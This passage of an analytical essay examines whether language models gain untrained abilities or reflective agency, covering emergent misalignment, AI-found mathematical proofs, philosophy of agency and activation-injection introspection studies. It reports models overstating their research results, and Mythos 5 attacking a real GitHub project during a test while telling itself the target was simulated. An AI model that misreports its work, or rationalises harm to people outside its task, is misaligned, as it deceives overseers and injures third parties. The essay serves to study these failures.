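Here h is the list of activations for the test prompt, and μ is the average of such lists over the fine-tuning prompts. A distance of zero means the two point in the same direction. The closer a test prompt was to the fine-tuning prompts, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

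Their other results also suggest that the misalignment depends on the training data. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced the misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. In one of their models, they associated a direction in activation space with misalignment after training on medical advice, and it was almost unrelated to the direction they found after training on insecure code. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single persona causes the misalignment in every case.

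The correlation of −0.73 is impressive, but it predicts only which prompts will be most affected once someone has chosen the fine-tuning data. It does not show that anyone could have predicted the phenomenon before Betley's group found it by accident. The figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the strongest correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern.

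*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds a reason to be cautious about how stable the effect is. It reproduced the misalignment and at first found that a few good examples removed it almost immediately. But much of that apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Emergent misalignment is good evidence that narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that training. It is weaker evidence that such training produces new abilities, because GPT-4o could already describe crimes and write dialogue for villains, and fine-tuning changed when it did so.

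### Proofs that did not exist

Mathematics offers a way around the problem of searching the training data. If nobody had proved a conjecture, a model cannot have copied the proof. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* introduces the conjecture through two quantities that look almost the same. For a square table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

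$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

For a table with 13 rows and 13 columns, the determinant and the permanent each combine more than six billion products. A shortcut computes the determinant in only a couple of thousand steps. The new theorem shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only additions and multiplications. The number of steps such a method needs cannot stay within any fixed power of the table's size as the table grows.

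An internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, and OpenAI published its own about six hours later. Both companies published their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the two approaches differ, which makes it unlikely that both models found the same unpublished argument in their training data.

On December 2, Anthropic published a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month. Mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator, roughly the equivalent of a matrix in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself when it acts on a separable complex Hilbert space, a standard kind of space. Claude constructed an operator that does not.

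These results settle one part of the dispute by showing that models can produce correct and important answers that were not in their training data. They also count against Rogers and Luccioni's 2024 argument that language models, unlike programs that play chess or Go, can get new knowledge only from sources that people create, so computation can take them only as far as the data goes. In mathematics, a proof checker can check arguments that no person has written, much as the rules of Go determine who has won a game that nobody has played before.

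It is much less clear that the proofs demonstrate a new kind of ability. The training data contain many proofs, developers commonly reward models for correct ones, and both companies wanted their models to do mathematics. So although these proofs were new, proving theorems is not an untrained ability in any of the three senses.

Nolfi's conjecture about the limits of language models survives for a similar reason. He suggested that models trained to predict human text would acquire only kinds of ability that people already have, though possibly at a superhuman level. People already prove theorems, so a model that proves them is not a counterexample. He also excluded systems that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaZero, which mastered Go by playing against itself. Developers now train language models partly by trial and error, so his conjecture no longer covers the strongest of them.

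New methods would be better evidence of untrained abilities than new answers to individual problems. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI published nine more papers the day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs. One of them settled how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two square matrices must grow with their size, a question open since 1969. The article says many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are arrays of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. It concludes that AI seems to be creating general mathematical tools as well as solving individual problems.

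Whether inventing such a tool counts as a new ability depends on how finely one divides abilities. The models have become far better at something they could already do if "doing mathematics" is one ability, but they may have acquired several abilities that no one taught them if each way of reasoning counts separately. To support the argument about AGI, models would have to show something stronger than either, competence in fields where they had little relevant data and no reliable reward.

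### A training method the models had not seen

Research on AI is a harder test of invention, because no proof checker can verify an idea for training a model, so researchers have to test it by experiment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently devised. Of the two models that had not seen the human method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

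Two newer models did better, though they did not fully solve the task either. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent one. This is the contamination problem again. Once people publish the method, later models are likely to encounter it in training, so a test of this kind is useful only for a short time.

Epoch AI's result shows that success in mathematics does not automatically carry over to research where feedback is slow and expensive. But it covers only one method and two models, and neither model was the internal Claude model that proved VP ≠ VNP a few weeks later. The 15 percent could reflect a weak ability to invent training methods or a familiar technique that happened to help a little, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

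## What reflective agency is

A system can prove a theorem without considering whether it is worth proving. According to the argument that emergence could soon bring about AGI, both general intelligence and reflective agency might appear in larger networks. But success at hard tasks is evidence only of intelligence. To look for reflective agency, researchers need to know what it adds to the ordinary pursuit of goals.

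### From thermostats to principles

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and responds to them, such as a thermostat. A slightly narrower definition also requires it to learn and pursue a goal, as a simple program that learns to play noughts and crosses does. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) is concerned with the kind of agency that might make an AI system matter morally, so it sets these cases aside and describes three more demanding levels, each of which includes the one before.

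1. Intentional agency is the capacity to pursue goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions. The smoker wants a cigarette, believes there is a packet in the drawer and opens the drawer.
2. Reflective agency adds the ability to accept or reject those attitudes. The smoker notices the craving, wants it not to win and shuts the drawer.
3. Rational agency adds the ability to ask whether the attitudes are justified and to adopt principles as rules of conduct. The smoker weighs the pleasure against the risk of cancer and decides never to keep cigarettes in the house.

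Reflection in this sense doesn't have to involve reasoning. Someone may recoil from his own envy without asking whether envy is ever justified. Reflection also comes in degrees. Long and colleagues think many animals have a limited ability to represent their own mental states.

### Frankfurt's wanton

The idea of desires about desires comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Course notes from Pomona College give its definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a second-order desire for a certain first-order desire to be one's will.

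Frankfurt distinguishes second-order desires from second-order volitions with the example of a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them. The doctor does not want to take the drug, so he has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt thought that only second-order volitions make a creature a person. He used the word "wanton" for a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions, and he counted all non-human animals, young children and some adults as wantons.

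He then compared two addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him, and when it does, he can say that he acted against his will. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, perhaps for the drug and for a night's sleep, but has no preference about which one moves him. A wanton may be good at working out how to get the drug, and Frankfurt was willing to call it rational in the sense that it can reason about means. That is much less than Long's group requires for rational agency.

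The Pomona College notes raise an obvious difficulty with this account. If a desire needs endorsement, the desire that endorses it may need endorsement too, so it is unclear why the account stops at the second order. In his later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously* and *Getting It Right* (2005), Frankfurt puts less weight on layers of desire and more on identification, a person's acceptance of a desire as their own. He regards this acceptance as normal and so common that people rarely notice it. On this view, reflection can begin when a desire seems alien and end when the person has accepted or rejected it. Frankfurt imagines suddenly wanting to kill his beloved son. Because he rejects the desire completely, it doesn't give him even a weak reason to act.

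### Korsgaard on reasons

In *The Sources of Normativity*, one of the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Christine Korsgaard describes what happens when someone steps back from a desire. A person who turns attention to an impulse to act is no longer simply driven by it and has to decide whether it is a reason. For Korsgaard, a reason to act or to believe something is an impulse that survives this scrutiny.

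Korsgaard also sees the threat of a regress. She answers that people choose by principles they regard as expressing who they are, for example as a friend, a citizen or a member of a religion. She calls this a practical identity, a description under which someone values their life. It is not a theory about oneself, and Korsgaard doesn't think introspection is especially reliable. A test for AI that demanded perfect self-knowledge would exclude people too.

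Korsgaard denies that an adult could be a wanton. She argues that someone who follows every passing desire must be acting on the principle that the desire of the moment is a reason, and that commitment to this principle is a second-order volition. Her argument assumes that a mind able to reflect cannot act without treating something as a reason, but Frankfurt's wanton addict seems to act without doing so. Her account is also closer than Frankfurt's to what Long's group calls rational agency, because she treats reflection as a search for reasons, while he requires only that a person take a stand on their desires.

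### What reflective agency is not

Intelligence can exist without reflection. Frankfurt's example is an insect that escapes a swatting hand by continually adjusting its movements, without deliberating. Reflection does not require high intelligence either. A person who is bad at puzzles may realise that he enjoys humiliating his brother, dislike that about himself and stop doing it.

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it works without human direction. A robot vacuum cleaner can do this for weeks without assessing any of its aims. A prisoner whose guards control his whole day lacks autonomy in this sense but can still reconsider what he wants from life. Philosophers in Kant's tradition, including Korsgaard, use "autonomy" to mean governing oneself by one's own principles, which is much closer to reflective agency.

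Self-description and reflection can occur separately. One line of code can print "I have reconsidered my goals" even if the program has no goals, and a person can decide to give up a grudge, and do so, without telling anyone.

Consciousness is harder to separate from reflection. A baby in pain is presumably conscious but doesn't assess its desires. Whether anything could reflect without being conscious is disputed. Long and colleagues describe one view on which a state counts as a belief or desire if it guides behaviour in the right way, and another on which having the state must also feel like something. On the first view, an unconscious machine could be a reflective agent. Frankfurt and Korsgaard don't give an example of an unconscious reflective agent, since both describe reflection as something a conscious mind does.

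### The biological account

A rival tradition starts with living things rather than human decisions. One reason, according to Pacherie's *Agency* (2026), is that philosophers who model agency on intentional action find it difficult to explain its simpler forms. A bacterium swimming towards sugar seems to be doing something, even if it has no beliefs.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), propose three conditions that are individually necessary and together sufficient for agency.

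1. Individuality: the system sets itself apart from its surroundings, so that no observer has to decide where it ends.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings, because it regulates the exchange at least some of the time.
3. Normativity: it does so according to norms of its own, by which it can succeed or fail.

A gas in a container fails the first condition because only the container gives it a boundary. A kitten warmed by its mother fails the second because the mother does the warming. The tremors of Parkinson's disease fail the third because they come from the person's body but serve none of the person's norms. The bacterium meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane and chemistry, steers towards food, and falls apart without it. Because it can fall apart, it has something at stake, and sugar is good for it whatever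 an observer may think.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply these conditions to language models and judge that the models fail the first and third and partly fail the second. They also allow agency to be based on habits, not only on metabolism. A person's habits can sustain one another through action and form an identity with its own norms, such as those of a philosopher who struggles to write a good paper. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde had already said that their definition is not restricted to living organisms.

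Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, is stricter. He gives three differences between organisms and algorithms:

1. Organisms manufacture themselves. A cell's metabolism makes its proteins and fats, these fold and assemble inside the cell, and the resulting membrane keeps the interior in the condition that metabolism needs.
2. Organisms are embodied, in the sense that they have no separate hardware and software. Genes encode the enzymes that read genes, whereas developers design software to run independently of the physical details of a machine.
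3. Organisms live in a "large world" of scarce and ambiguous information, where they must work out what the problem is. Algorithms receive well-defined data.

Jaeger concludes that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, usually from its programmers. He also argues that agency depends on how a system is organised, not on its size. If so, making a language model bigger would never turn it into an agent.

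### The premise that divides them

The biological account rests on the premise that a goal belongs to a system only if it arises from the system's own activity of sustaining itself. On the functional view, a state is a goal if it combines with beliefs to guide behaviour, regardless of where it came from or what would happen to the system if the goal went unmet. Supporters of the two views could therefore agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

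Barandiaran and colleagues support their view with a regress argument. If an observer has to decide what counts as the system, something must make the observer an individual, and the explanation can't rely on further observers forever. This is a good reason to think that some things are individuals in their own right, but it does not show that only self-producing things are.

Frankfurt's later lectures suggest a reply to Jaeger's objection that a machine's goals come from outside it. Frankfurt holds that people become responsible for their characters by identifying with their inclinations, even if they did nothing to produce them. People don't choose the desires that evolution and upbringing give them, and on this view a machine could likewise make a goal installed by programmers its own if it were able to assess and adopt it. Jaeger could answer that his objection concerns how a system works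 now rather than its history, since a bacterium's present activity keeps both it and its goal in existence. But people also devote themselves to goals that do nothing for their survival, and some die for them. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this by appealing to identities built from habits. The more their explanation relies on habits, however, the less obvious it is that software could never have the right organisation.

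### Five cases

The two views give these verdicts:

| Case | Functional view | Biological view |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | An agent only in the broadest sense | Not an agent: people set its target, and a cold room does it no harm |
| Chess engine | Pursues a goal and perhaps has beliefs and intentions, but cannot reject winning as an aim | Not an agent: it has nothing to lose |
| Frankfurt's wanton | An intentional agent but not a reflective one | An agent, because it is a living creature that acts to sustain itself |
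| Person under hypnosis | A reflective agent who may not be reflecting on this act | An agent, though this particular movement may not be an action |
| Program that prints "I have reconsidered my goals" | Not a reflective agent, because nothing has changed except the text | Not an agent |

Whether the chess engine has beliefs or intentions depends on how much each requires. Leela Chess Zero represents good moves for later turns, which is at least similar to having a plan. But it can only change its plan for winning and has no way to evaluate whether it should be trying to win.

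Hypnosis is a difficult case for both Frankfurt's account and the biological account. Suppose a hypnotist has told a man to open the window when a bell rings, and the man does so without wondering why. He still has the capacity to reflect, so he remains a reflective agent, much as a sleeping person does. His desire to open the window resembles what Frankfurt describes as an impulse to which a person is a mere bystander. If the man later examined the desire and accepted it, Frankfurt would have to count it as the man's own despite its origin. On the biological account, whether the desire is his depends on whether he has adopted the hypnotist's instruction as his own norm, as people adopt social norms.

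If a machine examined its aims, gave some of them up and acted accordingly, but did not sustain itself and had nothing at stake, the functional view would count it as reflective and the biological view would not count it as an agent at all. None of the five cases is such a machine. Whether one exists is an empirical question, but calling it a reflective agent depends on the disputed premise.

### Observable marks

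On a functional account, a system must do three things to show that it is a reflective agent. These are evidence of reflective agency rather than a strict definition of it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict assesses and rejects his craving but keeps taking the drug, so one failure to act on a decision doesn't prove a lack of reflection. A system that examines a sound aim and keeps it has not failed either, so a fair test must include an aim the system has good reason to drop.

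1. Accurate self-report: what the system reports about its aims matches what actually drives its choices, according to separate evidence from its behaviour or its internal workings. If researchers alter an aim inside the system, the report should change too.
2. Revision of an aim after assessing it: the system gives up or changes the aim itself, not just the means of achieving it, and would have kept the aim if the assessment had come out the other way.
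3. Later conduct that follows the revision: the system acts on the new aim in unfamiliar situations, without a reminder, even when the old aim would have led it to do something else.

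## Whether language models could become reflective agents

Language models learn to predict text in which people examine their own aims, such as diaries, novels, court statements and letters to advice columnists. This suggests how reflective agency could arise in a language model even if nobody designed it.

1. People write for reasons, so a network that predicts their text well has to model what they believe and want.
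2. The network can apply its model of agents to the system it is part of.
3. Developers train systems on long tasks, which rewards the systems that notice and correct their own mistakes.
4. So a system could come to assess its own aims and act on the result.

Premise 1 has the most support. Othello-GPT formed a representation of the board just by learning to predict moves, and GPT-4o has internal features for character types, including the "toxic persona" involved in emergent misalignment. Neither result shows that models represent people's motives accurately, but the argument requires only a rough representation of agents.

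Premise 2 is harder to establish. A novelist can model a murderer without being one, and the network may model the system it belongs to as just another character. To model that character correctly, the network needs information about the system, which could come from the system's output or its internal activations. Reading the output would be enough to catch many mistakes, but the system would learn no more about its aims than a careful outside observer could.

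Premise 3 is true of means but doubtful for ends. An agent repairing a program earns its reward when the program works, so training favours agents that abandon a failing approach. It doesn't favour agents that assess whether the program is worth repairing, because an agent that gave up the task would earn nothing. This kind of training leads towards something like a chess engine, which can change its plan for winning but not its aim of winning. Developers also reward models for refusing harmful requests, which requires assessing an aim, but here the developers have asked for the assessment.

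### What a next-token predictor can believe

An agent must have beliefs and desires before it can assess them. Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a bare language model has no beliefs. Suppose Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. Bob knows that Alice asked, has some idea of what she wants to know, and can check his answer in an atlas. A model that gives the same answer has only estimated that "Burundi" is likely to come next. According to Shanahan, this is not a belief about Africa, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is not a belief about stars.

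Shanahan also explains why the model seems like a person. In a simple chatbot, the software adds hidden text before the user's question that introduces a conversation with a clever AI agent, and the model continues the script. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, develops this idea by treating a chatbot's persona as a character that the model plays. On this view, if a chatbot announces that it has reconsidered its goals, the model is writing dialogue for that character. The paper also warns that a system playing a character who wants to survive could do real harm if it had access to tools.

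Shanahan anticipates the reply that training might have produced internal mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs. He answers that, whatever those mechanisms are, a bare model cannot check what it says against anything outside its text. This objection concerns the model's connections to the world, so a bigger model would not overcome it, though a better-connected system might. Shanahan accepts that it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs, and he does not rule out that a system built on a language model could have them.

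Today's agents partly meet his condition. When a harness runs a test and returns an error, the agent can drop its assumption about what was wrong with the program. It is then responding to evidence from outside the text, even if the network's weights stay the same. Shanahan remained cautious about an early robot that used a language model to choose its actions, because the model had learned language from text alone and not by doing things with other speakers. This is a reason to think such a system's beliefs would be unlike a person's, but not a strong reason to think it has none.

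His view of further training has held up less well. He held that training on human ratings leaves a model of human text, only slightly skewed towards what the raters like. That was reasonable when people supplied the ratings, but it poorly describes a model rewarded by a proof checker. That reward depends on whether an argument is valid, so the model can learn to produce arguments that no person has written.

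Memory and tools do much less to answer the objections of Barandiaran and Almendros. They compare a bare model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They accept that a system that stores notes, makes plans and criticises its own output can partly steer itself, which helps it meet their condition that an agent be an active source of its interactions with its surroundings. But they still see no individual, because it is unclear whether the system is the prompt, the parameters that transform it or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it computes. They also argue that nothing goes well or badly for the system, since it does not fall apart when it fails. Rewards do not change this, because someone else sets them.

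That objection rests on the biological account of agency, so no improvement in performance could answer it. Someone who holds the functional view can reject that account but still has to say which system is supposed to be reflecting. The same weights may be running in thousands of conversations at once, and a judgement made in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

Barandiaran and Almendros also claim that a model never notices its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to, which researchers can test without settling that dispute. An experiment on self-report produced an apparent counterexample. A model had just denied that anything unusual was happening when it wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, remarked that this was odd and withdrew the denial. But the researchers had told it in the prompt to look out for something of the kind, so the correction was not entirely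 unprompted.

### Whether models can report their own states

The first mark of reflective agency is accurate self-report. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test of it. As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did this better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model therefore seemed to have information about itself that its behaviour did not reveal. But it may have got that information by running through the situation and seeing what answer came out, which does not require representing its own states. Song and colleagues also found no such advantage when they asked models which sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

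Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a more direct method, changing a model's activations so that the correct report was known in advance. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern at one layer while the model answered a question:

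$$v = a_{\text{bread}} - a_{\text{average}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the list of activations at that layer, h′ is the altered list, and α sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into the network and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the concept and reported the injection before mentioning the word. Without the last condition, a model could succeed by writing "bread" for no apparent reason and then inferring from its own text that something was wrong.

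Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 runs without an injection, it never reported one. The injections did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions where the right answer was no, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the result. But Lindsey warns that the model may have made up any further details about what the injected thought was like. When he didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

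Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Frankfurt's idea of identification. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked about it afterwards. Opus 4.1 dismissed "bread" as an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intended. The model's judgment of whether an output was its own therefore seems to depend on its earlier activations. However, the model had not chosen the word it accepted, and accepting a word as intended is much less than endorsing a desire.

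Other researchers have repeated the main experiment with models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large models and found that the models detected an injection far more often than they identified the concept. Alibaba's Qwen3 made 4,733 wrong guesses, about three quarters of which were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to a well-known account of human introspection, in which people notice that something is unusual and then make up an explanation. They also found that an injection could make Qwen3 agree to absurd statements. At one setting, it said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so a general tendency to agree did not fully explain its reports. But with injections at many other layers, it was just as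 likely to say that a different model had received one as to say that it had received one itself.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) argues that models do register the content of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald reply that its method does not clearly distinguish a model recognising a concept from a model simply being more likely to mention it.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues traced how Google's Gemma 3 notices injections. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the injected concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that the two abilities can occur separately.

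*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no such ability in eight smaller models. When an altered run was compared with an unaltered one, the altered run got the higher detection score 50.07 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and perfect detection 100 percent. Yet a linear probe on the activations detected the alterations with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent in another, so the information was inside the network but did not reach the answer. One of the eight models always gave the same answer, but it tended to state lower confidence when Ferrara had altered its activations.

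| Study | Model | Injections noticed | Noticed and named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | not listed separately | about 20% | 0 in 100 runs |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | up to 54% | up to 14% | 0 in 30 runs |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | up to 32% | up to 13% | 0 in 50 runs |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3, 27 billion | 11% | 5% | 0% |
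| Ferrara | Eight models, 0.5 to 15 billion | no better than chance | not applicable | not applicable |

The studies used different layers, injection strengths and grading methods, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Model size may explain part of the gap between Ferrara's models and the rest, but not all of it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 almost never reported an injection.

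Singh and colleagues also question what the successes mean. In Lindsey's experiment, the statements "someone altered my activations" and "something here is odd" are true in exactly the same runs. To separate the two, they added runs with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported an injection in these runs too. When asked to choose between a change to the prompt, a change to the activations and no change, the models could not reliably tell the first two apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting irregularity. They point out that a one-line rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number crossed a threshold, and that this would not count as introspection.

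*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) partly answers them. Its models had to say where in the text an injection had occurred, or that there had been none. When the researchers switched off an internal gate, supplying the position information was not enough to restore correct reports. This is evidence against a direct route from the disturbance to the answer. The first stage may still be only an anomaly detector, as the researchers acknowledge.

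This evidence concerns single words that a researcher put into the network, whereas a reflective agent has to know about its aims. Two earlier experiments are more relevant. Betley and colleagues (2025), cited by Lederman and Mahowald, fine-tuned models to make risky choices and found that the models could describe this tendency when asked. Plunkett and colleagues (2025), cited by Singh and colleagues, trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features in a decision and found that the models reported those weights accurately. Plunkett's group acknowledges that such reports may come from stored knowledge and not from observing the decision as it happens. But stored knowledge could be enough for the first mark, since people also know that they are impatient without noticing it every time.

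### Stable preferences and conflicting beliefs

Reflection also needs something fairly stable to reflect on. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. They gave each outcome x an average value μ and a spread σ, so that

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

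where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two values into a probability. If two outcomes are equally valuable on average, the model should choose each half the time. The scale fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and larger models were less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Some of the preferences were ones that no developer would have chosen, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others.

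The growing consistency is evidence of structure, and it seems to come with scale, but it isn't yet evidence of desires. The questions forced a choice, with no option to rate two lives as equal. People's writing also reflects fairly consistent preferences, and a better predictor of that writing should give more consistent answers even if those answers don't affect anything else it does. On the functional view, a preference counts as a desire only if it guides what the system does when nobody is asking about preferences. Even then, it would be a first-order desire, which Frankfurt's wanton also has.

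A second line of work looks for metacognitive monitoring, in which a system tracks its own processing. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who sorted sentences into two groups by the activations each one produced in a model. Ji-An and colleagues then showed the model examples from both groups and asked it to sort new sentences. Its accuracy was well above chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

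But the sentences described actions, some of them unethical, and the groups largely separated those from the rest, so the model could have sorted the sentences by their text alone. When Singh and colleagues trained the sorting rule on shuffled labels, the groups still reflected the activations but no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would have got by always naming the larger group.

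A similar problem affects an experiment on belief by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). They gave models false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the learned answer and the false one competed inside the network. The models could partly predict the outcome of this competition. Singh's group predicted it as well or better with a simple classifier that saw only representations of two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", and none of the model's later processing. Perhaps the models had only learned that some names are more familiar than others. The two experiments don't rule out monitoring, but they give little reason to believe that it occurs.

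### Acting against a stated judgement

An accident in July 2026 provides evidence about whether a model's judgements control its conduct. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, when the model attacked a software project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attack did no real-world harm.

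The Institute then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. As The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* explains, the researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. When they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, the model attacked just as often.

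Before an attack, the model often concluded, on poor grounds, that the target was part of a simulation. It never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real, which is why the Institute calls this motivated reasoning. Anthropic had found something similar in other incidents that it disclosed in September, in which its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

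One interpretation is that there was no reflective agency here. The model can produce a moral judgement on request, as it can produce a sonnet, but the judgement has no connection with whatever drives its actions. The other interpretation is that this is ordinary weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgement. People often do that and are still reflective agents, and Frankfurt's unwilling addict does it whenever he takes the drug.

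The addict knows what he is doing while he does it, so the comparison with him is not very close. Mythos 5 gave its judgement in one run and attacked in another, and in the attacking run it had often persuaded itself that nobody would be hurt. That is more like self-deception, as when an embezzler decides that the firm will never miss the money. An excuse in the model's reasoning is weak evidence of reflection, or of anything like a conscience to satisfy, even though Frankfurt's wanton has no need of excuses. Human writing is full of excuses, and if training rewards a model for completing tasks, it also reinforces whatever reasoning led to completion, good or bad.

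A better way to decide would be to look for signs of a struggle. The unwilling addict may throw away his supply, ask a friend to stop him, or regret the lapse afterwards and behave differently for a while. If a model judged an action harmful and, without a reminder, took steps to prevent itself from doing it later, its judgment would be hard to explain as an isolated answer to a question. The replay results show no signs of such a struggle. They count against the claim that Mythos 5 meets the third mark, conduct that follows from its own assessment, at least when an assigned task conflicts with that assessment.

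These problems do not reveal a limit on language models in general. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar ones in models from several companies, but the rates vary widely. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs and three other models did so in between 0 and 13 percent. The lower rates are reassuring about safety but provide little evidence about reflection. Counting attacks cannot show whether a model refrained because it judged the attack to be wrong or because training made attacks of that kind unlikely.

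### Whether any of this emerged

Nobody trained Claude or Gemma to detect injected concepts, in the sense that no reward referred to that ability. But it did not appear just because networks grew. Lindsey tested several base models, which had only gone through pre-training, and none detected injections more often than it raised false alarms. Among the models with further training, Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable and the best at the task, but the others' performance did not closely follow their capability.

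Macar and colleagues found the stage at which the ability appears by testing OLMo, a model whose developers have released copies from each stage of training. After pre-training and after fine-tuning on good answers, the model could not tell whether an injection had occurred. It could do so after direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. When Macar's group repeated this step with different data, pairs on any one subject produced some of the ability, and no subject was essential. But the ability practically vanished when the group shuffled which answer counted as better. The contrast between good and bad answers therefore seems to matter more than their subject. It is not clear why this contrast would help a model notice changes to its own activations.

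Training can also hide the ability. Developers teach models to refuse some requests, and models often learn to deny having thoughts. When Macar's group removed the internal direction associated with refusal from Gemma 3, the model detected 64 percent of injections instead of 11 percent, though its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7 percent. A model's denial that it has inner states is therefore poor evidence that it has none. A claim to have them would also be poor evidence if developers had rewarded the model for making it.

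This problem is more serious for reflection on aims, because developers now train for something very like it. In constitutional AI, a method that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, a model criticises its own answers using written principles and revises them. Developers train the model on the revised answers, then train it further with rewards from a second model that has learned the principles. If a model trained this way reconsiders an aim and gives it up, it is doing something close to what its developers taught it.

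That would not make the reflection less genuine on the functional view, since the origin of an aim doesn't matter on that view. But such training removes much of the support for the original argument, which was meant to show that reflective agency could arise without being designed. Researchers could test that claim the way Macar's group tested introspection. They would take copies of a model from before and after each stage of training, give each copy an aim it has good reason to drop, and find the stage at which the copies begin to drop it.

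## What makes a forecast of AGI testable

A forecast of AGI is testable only if the forecaster states in advance what would count against it. Researchers can test a claim about an existing model by running the model, but nobody has yet built the systems that an AGI forecast concerns. The forecast therefore needs a date, a description of the event that lets other people check whether it happened and, if the forecast is a probability, a way to score it.

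### Claims that rule something out

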